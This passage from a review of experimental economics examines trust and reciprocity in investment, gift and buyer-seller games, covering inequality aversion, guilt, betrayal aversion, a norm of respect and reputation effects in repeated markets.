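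Another referee doubted that a person brings the same preferences to each game. On this view, people follow rules of thumb, and each game might bring a different one to mind. In the gift game, for example, the only possible action is giving money away, which may suggest to participants that they should. Cox left this question to later researchers. Brülhart and Usunier (2008), in *Verified Trust*, avoid comparing groups that play different games by using tests of altruism and trust that compare decisions within one treatment and by the same person.

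Having the same people play both games also has a drawback, because the order can affect their choices. In the experiment by Ashraf et al., trustors who had played the dictator games first sent 37 units in the trust game, while those who started with the trust game sent 52. Playing dictator first may have made people expect less of others, since those trustors also predicted slightly lower returns. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi warn about order effects but still recommend measuring trust as the difference between one person's choices in the two kinds of game. They describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan in which the same people played both. Participants sent $4.33 in the trust game and about $1.35 in the dictator game, so generosity accounted for only about 31% of the amount sent in the trust game. The people with the largest differences also tended to expect the largest returns, as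 they should if the difference measures trust. This is probably the best support for the subtraction.

### Trust replicates better than reciprocity

Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated all three games with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They used the same number of pairs as Cox but gave each player $1 instead of $10. Trustors sent 62 cents in the investment game and 36 cents in the gift game, nearly the same pattern as in Arizona. Trustees returned 63 cents in the investment game and 54 cents in the windfall game, and none of the tests showed a significant difference.

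Relative to the stakes, the online workers returned more than Cox's students did in both games. The part attributed to reciprocity shrank because the windfall players gave 54% of the original endowment, compared with 21% in Arizona. When Mayo and colleagues adjusted for how long people waited and how fast they decided, weak signs of reciprocity appeared. They made these adjustments after the main tests had failed, so the results aren't strong evidence.

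In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) got the same mixed result with American participants on Prolific, another online recruitment site. Trustors sent less when the other player couldn't return anything, but trustees returned about as much from a windfall as from money a trustor had chosen to send.

Anonymity may be part of the reason. In *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, Cox and Deck (2005) used a yes-or-no trust game in which both players got $5 if the trustor declined to trust. Otherwise, the trustee could either repay, leaving the trustor with $7.50 and the trustee with $12.50, or keep all $20. Under a double-blind procedure, 17 of 30 trustors trusted. Only 2 of 30 players gave up their $5 when the other player was sure to keep the $20, so the trustors were clearly showing trust. But only 4 of the 17 trustees repaid, slightly less than the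 third of players who chose the same split when the money was a windfall.

Cox and Deck then doubled the payoffs and let the experimenters see who chose what. This replicated an earlier experiment in which 75% of trustees had repaid. The windfall players still shared a third of the time, so the gap was now large. Doubling the payoffs while keeping the double-blind procedure made no difference. Cox and Deck conclude that people reciprocate when someone is watching, and not purely out of an internal rule.

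That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cox's own 2004 result, which showed reciprocity under a double-blind procedure, or with Johnson and Mislin's finding that the procedure makes no significant difference across replications. Only 17 trustees made the key decision, so chance could explain part of the conflict. A trustor who sends more also widens the payoff gap between the players, so the trustee's gratitude and dislike of the gap grow together. In *Trust and reciprocity*, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015) asked participants to decide for each possible amount, which let them compare responses at the same level of inequality, and they found reciprocity once they accounted for that inequality. Overall, Cox's finding about trustors is solid, but the finding about trustees depends on the participants and the procedure.

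### Inequality aversion

Economists have tried to explain generosity and repayment with a single preference. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. If a player earns *x* and the other player earns *y*, the player's satisfaction is

*x* − *a* × (the amount by which *y* exceeds *x*) − *b* × (the amount by which *x* exceeds *y*).

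Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The weight *a* measures how much the player minds being behind, and *b* measures how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is never larger than *a* and is always below 1, because someone with *b* = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead. A selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0.

Suppose both players in the investment game start with $10, the trustor sends *s*, and the trustee returns *r*. The trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *r*, so the trustee is ahead by 4*s* − 2*r*. Returning one more dollar costs the trustee a dollar but narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2*b* to them. A trustee with *b* above one half therefore returns money until the gap closes at *r* = 2*s*, when both players have 10 + *s*, and stops there because returning more would put them behind. A trustee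 with *b* below one half returns nothing.

The trustor has three outcomes to compare. Sending nothing leaves both players with $10 and is worth 10. Sending *s* to a fair trustee is worth 10 + *s*. Sending *s* to a selfish one leaves the trustor with 10 − *s* and 4*s* behind, which is worth 10 − *s* − 4*as*. If *p* is the chance of meeting a fair trustee, sending is better than not sending when

*ps* > (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*a*)*s*, or *p* > (1 + 4*a*) / (2 + 4*a*).

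The amount *s* cancels out, so a trustor who sends anything should send all $10. A trustor who doesn't mind being behind (*a* = 0) needs a chance above one half that the trustee will return two thirds of the money, and one who does mind needs a higher chance. The one-half threshold matches the earlier break-even point, because if half of the trustees do this, the average return is one third.

Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common each weight is from ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Their estimates for *a* give these requirements:

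| Weight on being behind (*a*) | Share of people | Chance of a fair trustee needed to send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 75% |
| 1 | 30% | 83% |
| 4 | 10% | 94% |

Fehr and Schmidt assume that 40% of people have a *b* of 0.6 and that everyone else has one of 0.25 or less. So 40% of trustees would return 2*s*, and no trustor in the table who knew these shares would send anything. The model can produce trust only if trustors are too optimistic or if fair trustees are more common than Fehr and Schmidt assume.

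The model does better with trustees. If 40% of them return two thirds of the money, the average return is 27%, and Cox's trustees returned 28%. But the model predicts that each trustee will either equalize payoffs or return nothing. Of the 13 trustees in Cox's experiment who held $30, three returned the $20 that equalizes payoffs and four returned nothing, but at least five returned something in between. Fehr and Schmidt found the same problem in dictator games, where many people give less than half but more than nothing. They suggest that the dislike of being ahead might grow faster than the size of the lead, which would explain partial sharing.

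The gift game is a bigger problem for inequality aversion. Both players start with $10, so any gift puts the giver behind, and someone who dislikes inequality should give nothing. Yet 19 of 30 people gave something. In the tripled dictator game that Ashraf et al. ran, the recipient started with nothing, so inequality aversion is a good reason to give. Each unit given narrows the gap by four, and a person with *b* above one quarter should give 25 of the 100 units, which leaves both players with the same amount. People gave 24% of their money in that game, but 36% in Cox's, where the theory predicts zero. Apparently many givers care more about the other person's gain, or the size of the total, than about equality.

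### Intentions and guilt

Inequality aversion depends only on who ends up with what, so it predicts that trustees return the same amount in the investment game and the windfall game, where the sums are identical. The online replications fit this prediction, but Cox's result doesn't. Two other theories can explain why a trustee might return more when a trustor chose to send the money.

One is intention-based reciprocity. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss as an alternative to their own, assumes that people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to hurt those who hurt them. Kindness depends on intention, so a trustor's decision to risk $10 counts as kind, but the result of a coin toss does not.

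Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, tested this with a yes-or-no game. If the trustor declined to trust, each player got $10. If the trustor trusted, the trustee could repay, which gave the trustor $15 and the trustee $25, or betray, which gave them $0 and $40. When the trustor had chosen to trust, 21 of 33 trustees repaid. When nobody had made a choice beforehand, 8 of 24 picked the same split, and when a coin flip had decided between trust and no trust, 7 of 20 did. Sharing therefore fell from about two thirds to about one third when the trustor had not chosen to trust. Cox and Deck report that McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) found much the same by forcing trustors to trust.

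Cox and Deck also ran a version in which the computer reversed the trustor's choice a quarter of the time. Trustees couldn't tell whether the trustor had chosen to trust them, but 11 of 20 still repaid. Trustees seem to give strangers the benefit of the doubt. Trustors didn't expect this, and only 34% of them trusted, compared with 50% in the ordinary game.

The other theory is guilt aversion. A guilt-averse trustee doesn't want to let the trustor down, so the trustee's guilt depends on how much they think the trustor expects back. In a simple version, a trustee who believes the trustor expects $10 but returns only $4 loses some satisfaction for each of the missing $6. If the guilt over each missing dollar outweighs the value of keeping it, the trustee returns the full $10. If the trustee believes the trustor expects nothing, keeping everything causes no guilt.

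Guilt aversion can also explain the results that seem to favor intentions. A trustor who chose to send money presumably hopes to get some of it back, while the partner of someone who received a windfall may expect nothing, so keeping the money disappoints them less. To tell the theories apart, experimenters need to observe or change what people expect.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let players communicate before the game and recorded their promises, lies and beliefs. Promises increased cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a promise raises the other player's expectations, which people then try to meet to avoid guilt. Players might instead have kept their word because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original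 ones. Promise-keeping thus persisted under the kind of anonymity that removed reciprocity in Cox and Deck's 2005 experiment.

It is less clear that guilt about expectations is the reason. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, used an experiment to separate the effect of making a promise from that of the other person's expectations. Changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises, and Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake. This weakens the best-known evidence for guilt aversion, though it doesn't show that people never feel guilty about disappointing someone. The finding also matters less for Cox's games, because players can't talk, so a trustee has no promise to keep and can only guess what the trustor hoped for.

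## What trustors expect, and why some trust beyond it

If trusting a stranger is only a bet on repayment, the decision depends on the chance of repayment the trustor expects and the lowest chance they would accept. A trustor who expects a 40% chance should trust if they need 30%, but not if they need 60%. Researchers have measured both numbers, and trustors don't treat trust as only a bet. In some experiments they want better odds from a person than from a lottery, and in others they accept odds from a person that they turn down in a lottery.

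### The lowest chance people would accept

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people for the lowest chance of repayment at which they would trust. Their game pays the trustor $10 for playing safe, $15 after repayment and $8 after betrayal, so trusting breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 29%.

The experiment had three versions, with different people in each. In the trust game, 31 trustors stated how likely repayment would have to be for them to trust their trustee. In the lottery, 25 people stated how likely winning $15 rather than $8 would have to be for them to give up a sure $10. In the "risky dictator game", 29 people faced the same lottery, but its outcome also set the payoff of a second person, who made no decision. That person received $15 if the first player won and $22 if the first player lost, as a trustee would. This version allows for feelings about the other person's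 payoff, because generosity could make the gamble more attractive and inequality aversion could make it less so, even when nobody chooses the outcome.

People had a reason to state their true minimum. Before the lottery, the experimenters sealed the real chance of winning in an envelope and taped it to the blackboard. Anyone whose minimum was higher than that chance received the $10, and everyone else played. Someone who would accept a 30% chance but says 50% would miss a gamble they wanted if the envelope held 40%. In the trust game, the real chance was the share of trustees who had chosen to repay. Across the sessions this was 9 of 31, or 29%, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser put 29% in the envelope for the other two versions.

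| Lowest acceptable chance | Lottery | Risky dictator game | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 37% | 32% | 54% |
| Median | 30% | 29% | 50% |
| Most common answer | 29% | 29% | 75% |

Trustors required a chance of a good outcome 22 percentage points higher than people did in the risky dictator game, which had the same possible payoffs for each player as the trust game. This difference was statistically significant, but the small difference between the lottery and the risky dictator game was not. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to betrayal aversion, meaning that losing money hurts more when another person chose the loss than when it happened by chance.

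The formula for the break-even rate gives an idea of how much more. Suppose leaving with $8 after a betrayal feels like leaving with $4. The break-even rate is then (10 − 4) / (15 − 4), or 55%, about what trustors asked for. The betrayal itself would feel as bad as losing another $4, twice the $2 they lose by not playing safe.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that a high minimum doesn't show which part of the gamble people dislike. Trustors might hate giving up control, worry about misjudging someone, feel uneasy about putting a stranger in an awkward position, or even dislike owing their winnings to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser point to experiments in which employers pay to punish workers who accept a high wage and then shirk. Anger at betrayal explains this punishment better than a dislike of losing control does, but the situation of employers and workers differs from that of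 strangers in a one-shot trust game.

### Later tests of betrayal aversion

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people generally wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser (2005), in *The Elasticity of Trust*, found that trust responds more to the likelihood and cost of betrayal in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

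However, *Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) describes a problem with the sealed envelope that also affects studies repeating the procedure. Trustors know that their odds depend on how other participants behave, and they can form beliefs about that behavior. Lottery players don't know where their number came from and may assume that any chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This difference wouldn't matter if people maximized expected utility, weighing each outcome by its probability, because their minimum acceptable odds would then depend only on the payoffs. But people often violate that assumption in experiments, so a gap between trustors' and lottery players' minimums could come from different beliefs about the odds on offer or from a dislike of unknown odds.

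According to Polipciuc's review, most studies that give people the same information about the odds in both games find no significant role for betrayal aversion. Two exceptions are an experiment that changed how players learned the outcome and one that Polipciuc ran with Strobel.

Evidence of betrayal aversion also depends on the partner's knowledge and incentives. In a study by Butler and Miller, described by Polipciuc, trustors knew that their partners were unaware of the consequences of their own choices. Betrayal aversion disappeared or reversed, as expected if people react to a partner's bad intentions. Polipciuc and Strobel found betrayal aversion in a trust game but not in a game where both players' interests coincided, which gave trustors little reason to suspect their partners.

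Betrayal by a member of one's own group might feel worse, or less likely, than betrayal by an outsider. In a study Polipciuc also describes, Bacine and Eckel compared partners from the same residential college with partners from other colleges and found more betrayal aversion towards outsiders. They did not hold beliefs about the odds of betrayal constant, though, so the result could reflect an expectation that outsiders betray more often rather than a stronger aversion to being betrayed by them.

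Polipciuc's own experiments did hold them constant. The university had randomly assigned first-year students to groups of about 60, who took their classes together. Students decided once about a partner from their own group and once about a partner from another. They played either the trust game or a version in which a computer drew the outcome from the trustees' actual decisions, so everyone was told the same thing about where the odds came from. The payoffs were 10 for playing safe, 15 after repayment and 5 after betrayal, so the break-even repayment rate was 50%.

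| Average lowest acceptable chance | Trust game | Computer draws the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One month after the groups formed | 61% | 53% |
| Seven months later | 58% | 62% |

The eight-point gap in the first experiment was only weakly significant in the basic comparison, and there was no betrayal aversion in the later experiment, seven months on. The partner's group did not significantly affect betrayal aversion in either experiment. In the later one, some trustors trusted their own group more in the first of their two decisions, but Polipciuc attributes this to beliefs about trustworthiness or concern for the other person's payoff.

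These results are not a decisive refutation. In the first experiment, only 65 of 173 people in the trustor's position understood the instructions well enough for Polipciuc to use their answers. Participants also earned tickets for a draw of €100 vouchers, and each had about a 2% or 3% chance of winning anything. A procedure this hard to understand is a problem for all of this research, including the studies that found a large gap.

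People also differ a good deal from one another. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (2015) compares each participant's answers in a trust game and in a risky dictator game, where chance decides the outcome. About 45% asked for better odds in the trust game, by 24 points on average, and 23% gave the same answer in both. The remaining 32% asked for better odds in the risky dictator game, by 21 points. The average gap was only 4 points because the differences in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Some of the 32% may really prefer to depend on a person, but careless answers would also produce differences in both directions.

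A gap also appeared in a brain-imaging study by Aimone and colleagues, described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, in which trustors made 41 yes-or-no decisions about human trustees and 41 about a computer. The computer's choices still determined what another person earned, so trustors could care about that person's payoff in both cases. They trusted the computer 63% of the time and the human trustees 49%, although male trustors accounted for the effect. Betrayal aversion is probably real for some people, but the 22-point gap in the original experiment seems too large to be typical.

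### Trusting against one's own estimates

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning have repeatedly found that people trust strangers more than they gamble, whereas betrayal aversion alone would lead them to trust less. In their yes-or-no game, the trustor starts with $5. If the trustor hands it over, the trustee receives $20 and can either return $10 or keep everything. Trustors who hand over the $5 break even on average if 50% of trustees return the $10.

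In two studies that they published in 2009, they asked trustors how likely they thought repayment was. They also asked for the lowest chance of winning at which the same people would bet the money in a lottery that doubled it or lost it. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer (2025), in *Trust versus Rationality*, report the results:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment that trustors expected, on average | 45% | 59% |
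| Chance of winning they required in the lottery, on average | 62% | 75% |
| Trustors whose estimate met their own requirement | 30% | 30% |
| Trustors who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Trustees who repaid | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people trusted as their own answers could justify. Trustors also greatly underestimated how often trustees would repay, and a trustor who never trusts never finds this out. Trusting was therefore a good bet, though most people who trusted didn't know it. Dunning and colleagues note that people still trust more when they expect repayment, and that raising their estimates of repayment raises both trust and earnings.

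People might misreport their beliefs, or give cautious numbers that they don't act on. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, avoided this problem by telling trustors the true odds of repayment. They collected decisions from 77 trustees, of whom 62% chose to repay, and sorted nearly all of them into one pool with 80% repayers and another with 46%. They then gave each of 75 trustors $5 and told them the odds for one pool. Each trustor decided whether to trust a trustee from that pool and whether to bet the $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn with the same odds.

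| Share who took the risk | Lottery | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of getting $10 | 78% | 70% |
| 46% chance of getting $10 | 29% | 54% |

At a 46% chance of repayment, handing over the money returns $4.60 on average, less than the $5 a trustor could keep. Most people refused that bet in the lottery but accepted it in the trust game. At 80%, the two games didn't differ significantly. The change in odds shifted the share who accepted by 49 percentage points in the lottery and 16 in the trust game, a significant difference. The change in trust wasn't significant by itself, but with 35 and 40 people in the two groups, that is weak evidence that trustors ignore the odds. The 2011 experiment gives stronger evidence that bad odds deter people much less from trusting than from gambling.

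Polipciuc objects that the lottery had no second player, so the extra trust could come from concern for the trustee, who receives $20 or $10 if the trustor trusts and nothing otherwise. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite another of their experiments, in which 57% of people trusted and 25% bet the same amount on a coin flip. When the coin flip also paid another participant what a trustee would have received, only 28% took it, so concern for the other person's payoff explains little of the difference. It also doesn't seem to matter that the trustee gets nothing if the trustor refuses, since Dunning and colleagues report that trust doesn't fall when the other person starts with an equal amount.

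### Refusing to trust as an insult

Dunning and colleagues explain the extra trust by a norm of respect. Keeping the $5 suggests that this particular stranger is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult someone like that even if they privately doubt the person's honesty. The same reluctance makes it hard to reject a financial adviser's recommendation after the adviser has disclosed a conflict of interest, because refusing would question the adviser's sincerity.

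They developed this account in a 2014 paper, *Trust at Zero Acquaintance*, whose results they review in *Trust versus Rationality*. The 2014 paper compares what people want to do with what they think they should do. Of the participants who trusted, 41% said they didn't want to or felt ambivalent about it, but only 18% said they shouldn't or felt ambivalent about whether they should. Participants' feeling that they should trust statistically explained the trust that their expectations and attitudes to risk could not.

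Trustors' emotions suggest that they trust more out of duty than for pleasure. They reported how they would feel about handing over the money and about keeping it. The best predictor of trust was agitation, meaning that people expected to feel tense, anxious or guilty if they kept the money. It explained 13% of the variation in decisions to trust, compared with 9% for the expected chance of repayment, 6% for the warm feeling of giving and 0.3% for willingness to take risks. All of these predictors are weak, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The direction of causation is also unclear, and Dunning and colleagues treat agitation as a sign that a norm is at work, not as the cause of trust.

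People don't seem to follow the norm to look good. In one of the 2014 studies, trustors trusted just as often when the decision was completely private, though trustees repaid less. Trust fell when the decision was hypothetical, even though trusting then cost nothing and could only improve a person's image.

The most direct test removed the trustee's character from the decision to repay. When the trustee chose whether to repay, 67% of trustors trusted. When the trustee had to flip a coin to decide, only 44% did, even though the odds of repayment were slightly better. Participants also thought it less rude and disrespectful for the trustor to keep the money when a coin would decide. The respect norm predicts this drop in trust, because refusing to bet on a coin implies nothing about the trustee's honesty. A coin can't betray anyone, so trust should have gone up if people mainly feared betrayal.

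Dunning and colleagues also compared the trust game with a prisoner's dilemma that had the same payoffs, in studies with 121 and 97 students. If the participant played safe, both players received $5. If the participant took the risk, both received $10 when the partner cooperated, but when the partner didn't, the partner received $15 and the participant nothing. The games differed only in presentation. In the trust game, the partner responded to a gesture of trust, while in the prisoner's dilemma, both players chose at the same time.

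| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the risk in the trust game | 63% | 56% |
| Took the risk in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 36% |
| Expected a good partner in the trust game | 44% | 49% |
| Expected a good partner in the prisoner's dilemma | 39% | 34% |

Expectations were somewhat lower in the prisoner's dilemma, which explains some but not most of the difference. Many participants were puzzled when the researchers told them the two games were essentially the same. In pilot studies, people had compared the prisoner's dilemma to chess, poker and roulette, and the trust game to doing a favor or giving a birthday present.

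This supports the idea that the game brings a social rule to mind. Similarly, many more trustors kept everything in Page and Putterman's diagram version, which dropped the language of sending money. But these results also limit the finding, because the norm may depend more on how experimenters describe the game than on its payoffs.

### Can trusting be a norm at all?

In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) reply that trusting others can never be a general social norm. If it were, selfish people would know they could exploit anyone who followed it, and bystanders would punish people who failed to trust. The paper cites Bicchieri and colleagues (2011) as evidence that such punishment does not happen.

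The argument works against a rule that everyone must always trust, but Dunning and colleagues need only a reluctance to refuse a particular person, whether face to face or identified by a code number. Guilt can sustain that reluctance without anyone else enforcing it, and the emotion they found was agitation. Exploitation is also less of a threat if most trustees repay, as 79% and 90% did in the 2009 studies. But "norm" then means a feeling of obligation, which is weaker than what many social scientists mean by the word. Krueger and colleagues accept the weaker claim that people see those who trust as more moral. They consider it an open question whether a norm makes people trust too much once other motives are taken into account.

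Krueger and colleagues also emphasize mental shortcuts, which could lead people to trust more than their expectations justify, even without a sense of duty. One shortcut is to focus on the trustor's own possible gains and losses and neglect the trustee's reasons to cheat. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, the researchers recorded which payoffs trustors looked up before deciding. Trustors often decided without learning how much the trustee could gain by keeping the money. They understood that greater temptation makes repayment less likely, but they underestimated the effect and didn't fully use their expectations in deciding.

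This shortcut could explain why trustors in the 2009 studies seemed to disregard their own pessimism. It explains the 2011 experiment less well, because trustors there knew the exact odds and had nothing to work out. It also can't easily explain why the same people took those odds into account in the lottery, or why a trustee's coin flip reduced trust even though the odds had improved.

### How betrayal aversion and excess trust can both hold

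Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that both sides are right, but about different decisions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people what odds they would need to trust someone from a group. Naming a high number insults nobody, so fear of betrayal can affect the answer. Fetchenhauer and Dunning gave people a specific partner and asked for a yes or no, so refusing meant judging that person.

Adding two costs to the break-even formula makes the idea precise. Let *c* be what feeling betrayed costs the trustor in dollars, and let *d* be what refusing a particular person costs them. Trusting is then worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)(*B* − *c*), refusing is worth *S* − *d*, and the break-even rate becomes

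*p* = (*S* − *B* + *c* − *d*) / (*G* − *B* + *c*)

Betrayal aversion raises this required rate, and reluctance to refuse lowers it. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the rate is 55% when *c* is $4 and *d* is zero, as calculated earlier. If *d* is also $4, the rate drops to 2/11, or 18%, below the 29% required if only money mattered. The same person could ask for 55% when filling out a form but trust at 20% when a partner is waiting. When the stakes are small, a slight reluctance to refuse is enough to lead someone to trust. At 46% odds in the $5 game, a trustor who doesn't mind risk gives up only 40 cents on average by trusting.

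The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that changed only whether trustors already had a partner they could insult by not trusting. Fetchenhauer and Dunning told some trustors that they already had a specific trustee, and over 60% handed over their money, although they thought that fewer than 40% of trustees would repay. Among trustors told that they would get a trustee only if they chose to trust, about 35% did, although the payoffs were the same.

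This account doesn't easily explain the brain-imaging study, in which people also made yes-or-no decisions but trusted a computer more than human trustees. That is almost the reverse of the coin-flip experiment, where trust fell from 67% to 44% when the trustee no longer had a choice. Perhaps people feel they are refusing a person when they make a single decision, but lose that feeling over 41 decisions in a row about trustees who made their choices earlier.

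Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, doubt that fear of betrayal matters once a person faces the actual decision. People say they would feel betrayed if the trustee kept everything, but Dunning and colleagues report that how betrayed they expect to feel doesn't predict whether they trust, while how agitated they feel about refusing does. If so, *c* in the formula would be large when people think about betrayal in advance and close to zero when they decide.

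## Thirty rounds with a new partner each time

Most experiments on betrayal aversion and respect ask people about one stranger, so they can't show how trust changes after people have dealt with several. Bolton and colleagues followed trust over thirty rounds in their buyer-seller game. They had sites such as eBay in mind, where Resnick and Zeckhauser had found that 89% of encounters between a buyer and a seller were one-off.

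If the buyer doesn't buy, both players keep 35 cents. If the buyer buys and the seller ships, each ends up with 50 cents, but if the seller cheats, the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets nothing. Buying therefore pays on average only if more than 70% of sellers ship.

### Three markets

The experimenters recruited 144 students at Penn State University and put 48 of them in each of three markets, in sessions of 16. Everyone knew there would be 30 rounds, and each student bought in half of them and sold in the other half.

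In the strangers market, nobody bought from the same person twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past. Each person bought in 15 rounds and there were 15 other people in the session, so they must have bought from each of the others once and sold to each of them once. Two people could therefore meet again with their roles reversed, which is slightly weaker than perfect stranger matching. But everyone was anonymous, so a cheated buyer couldn't recognize the seller later and retaliate.

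The records market used the same pairings, but each buyer first saw how often the seller had shipped and a round-by-round list of the seller's decisions. The computer kept these records, so they were complete and accurate, and sellers couldn't escape a bad record by changing their name. Records in online markets are less reliable. At the time, buyers on eBay left feedback on only about half of their purchases.

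In the partners market, the same two people stayed together for all 30 rounds. Buyers saw the same kind of record, although they had already experienced everything in it.

| Market | Buyers who bought | Sellers who shipped when paid | Completed trades | Average return on a 35-cent purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 39% | 14% | 19.5 cents |
| Records | 56% | 73% | 41% | 36.5 cents |
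| Partners | 83% | 87% | 74% | 43.5 cents |

The shipping rates come from a companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004). The original article puts the strangers' rate at "some 36%". Either figure is only a little over half of the 70% that buyers needed to break even, so buyers lost about 15 cents on average per purchase from a stranger. Sixteen of the 48 people in the strangers market earned less than the $10.50 they would have had if nobody had bought anything, while nobody in the records market earned less than that.

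Each market had only three sessions, so the averages are less certain than you would expect from the number of students. When Bolton and colleagues compared whole sessions, nearly all the differences between markets were statistically significant, but the difference in buying between the strangers market and the records market was only weakly significant.

Sellers in the strangers market shipped about as often as people who play just once. In a classroom experiment with the same payoffs, 37% of 30 sellers were willing to ship. Meeting a series of strangers evidently gives a seller no extra reason to be honest. But only 27% of the classroom buyers bought, compared with about 65% of buyers at the start of the strangers market. Bolton and Ockenfels (2008), in *The Limits of Trust in Economic Transactions*, suggest that buyers in the longer game hoped repetition would bring more cooperation.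 The stakes could also explain the difference, because a classroom buyer risked €3.50 instead of 35 cents, although only half of the classroom pairs were paid.

### How trust changed from round to round

Bolton and colleagues estimated how the chance of buying changed over the rounds, with a separate term for the last two. Their estimates translate into roughly these shares of buyers:

| Market | Round 1 | Round 28 | Round 30 |
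|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 64% | 18% | 13% |
| Records | 65% | 49% | 23% |
| Partners | 88% | 90% | 66% |

Buyers in the strangers market and the records market began with about the same trust, though only the second group had a good reason for it. Trust then fell steeply among strangers and slowly in the records market. Partners trusted more from the start, and their trust didn't decline until the last two rounds.

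The estimates assume a steady trend, but buying among strangers ended below 13%. Two later papers put it at 0.04% in the last round, which is impossible with 24 buyers. The intended figure is probably a share of 0.04, or one buyer out of 24.

Sellers in the strangers market also became less likely to ship. For a seller who hadn't shipped their previous order, the estimated chance of shipping fell from about 55% at the start to about 23% by round 28. Only about four of the 24 buyers were still ordering by then, so the later part of this trend is based on few decisions, and other experiments are better tests of whether trustees themselves change. In the other two markets, shipping had no significant trend before the last two rounds.

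### Why a selfish seller might be honest

If everyone knows that all sellers are selfish, backward induction rules out trade in all three markets. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small departure from this assumption can overturn the prediction.

In one model of repeated play, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A selfish player can pass for this type by cooperating. Once that player defects against someone who has just cooperated, both players know the defector is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. The defector therefore earns more in that round but nothing afterwards, when continued cooperation would have been profitable.

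Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0, while a player who defects alone gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. If the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is 10%, the proof implies that the selfish player will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain. That bound doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the two can cooperate for more than 900. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, and selfish players might keep cooperating until much closer to the end.

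The same idea applies to buyers and sellers. Suppose some sellers always ship, the rest are selfish, and buyers can see each seller's record. A selfish seller will keep the money from the last sale without shipping, so the last buyer buys only if the seller is at least 70% likely to be honest.

Now suppose the seller has two sales left and half of all sellers are honest. If every selfish seller cheated, only half of sellers would ship and nobody would buy. If every selfish seller shipped, the next buyer would see a clean record, still put the chance of honesty at 50%, and refuse to buy. Selfish sellers would therefore have no reason to ship.

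In equilibrium, out of 100 sellers, all 50 honest ones and about 21 of the 50 selfish ones ship. Honest sellers then make up 70% of the 71 with a clean record, which is just enough to make the next buyer willing to buy. The first buyer is also willing to buy, because 71% of sellers ship. Shipping costs selfish sellers 20 cents now but lets them gain an extra 35 cents by cheating the next buyer, so it is worth doing if the next buyer buys at least 57% of the time.

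With two sales left, buyers therefore need to believe that at least 49% of sellers are honest (70% of 70%), rather than 70%. Each additional sale multiplies this threshold by 0.7, so it is 34% with three sales left and about 3% with ten. With fifteen, the number of times each student sold, it is about 0.5%, so trade would start if buyers believed that one seller in 200 was honest.

Without records, none of this works, so in the strangers market the requirement stays at 70% in every round.

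In the classroom experiment, 37% of sellers were willing to ship with no reputation at stake, which suggests that far more than one in 200 sellers are honest. In one variation, every buyer received an extra 70 points whatever happened, so cheating left both players with 70 and shipping left the buyer far ahead. Only 7% of sellers shipped. In another, a random draw decided whether the buyer bought, and 33% shipped, about as many as when buyers chose. Most of the sellers who shipped seem to have been avoiding a very unequal outcome rather than rewarding the buyer's trust, which fits inequality aversion better than intention-based reciprocity.

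If buyers know that 37% of sellers are honest, the model predicts that selfish sellers will ship every time until they have three sales left. Trade should therefore be almost complete for most of the game in both the records market and the partners market. It reached 41% in the records market and 74% in the partners market, so the model gets the direction right but predicts far too much trade. Andreoni and Miller tested the original model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicts behavior well.

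### The last two rounds

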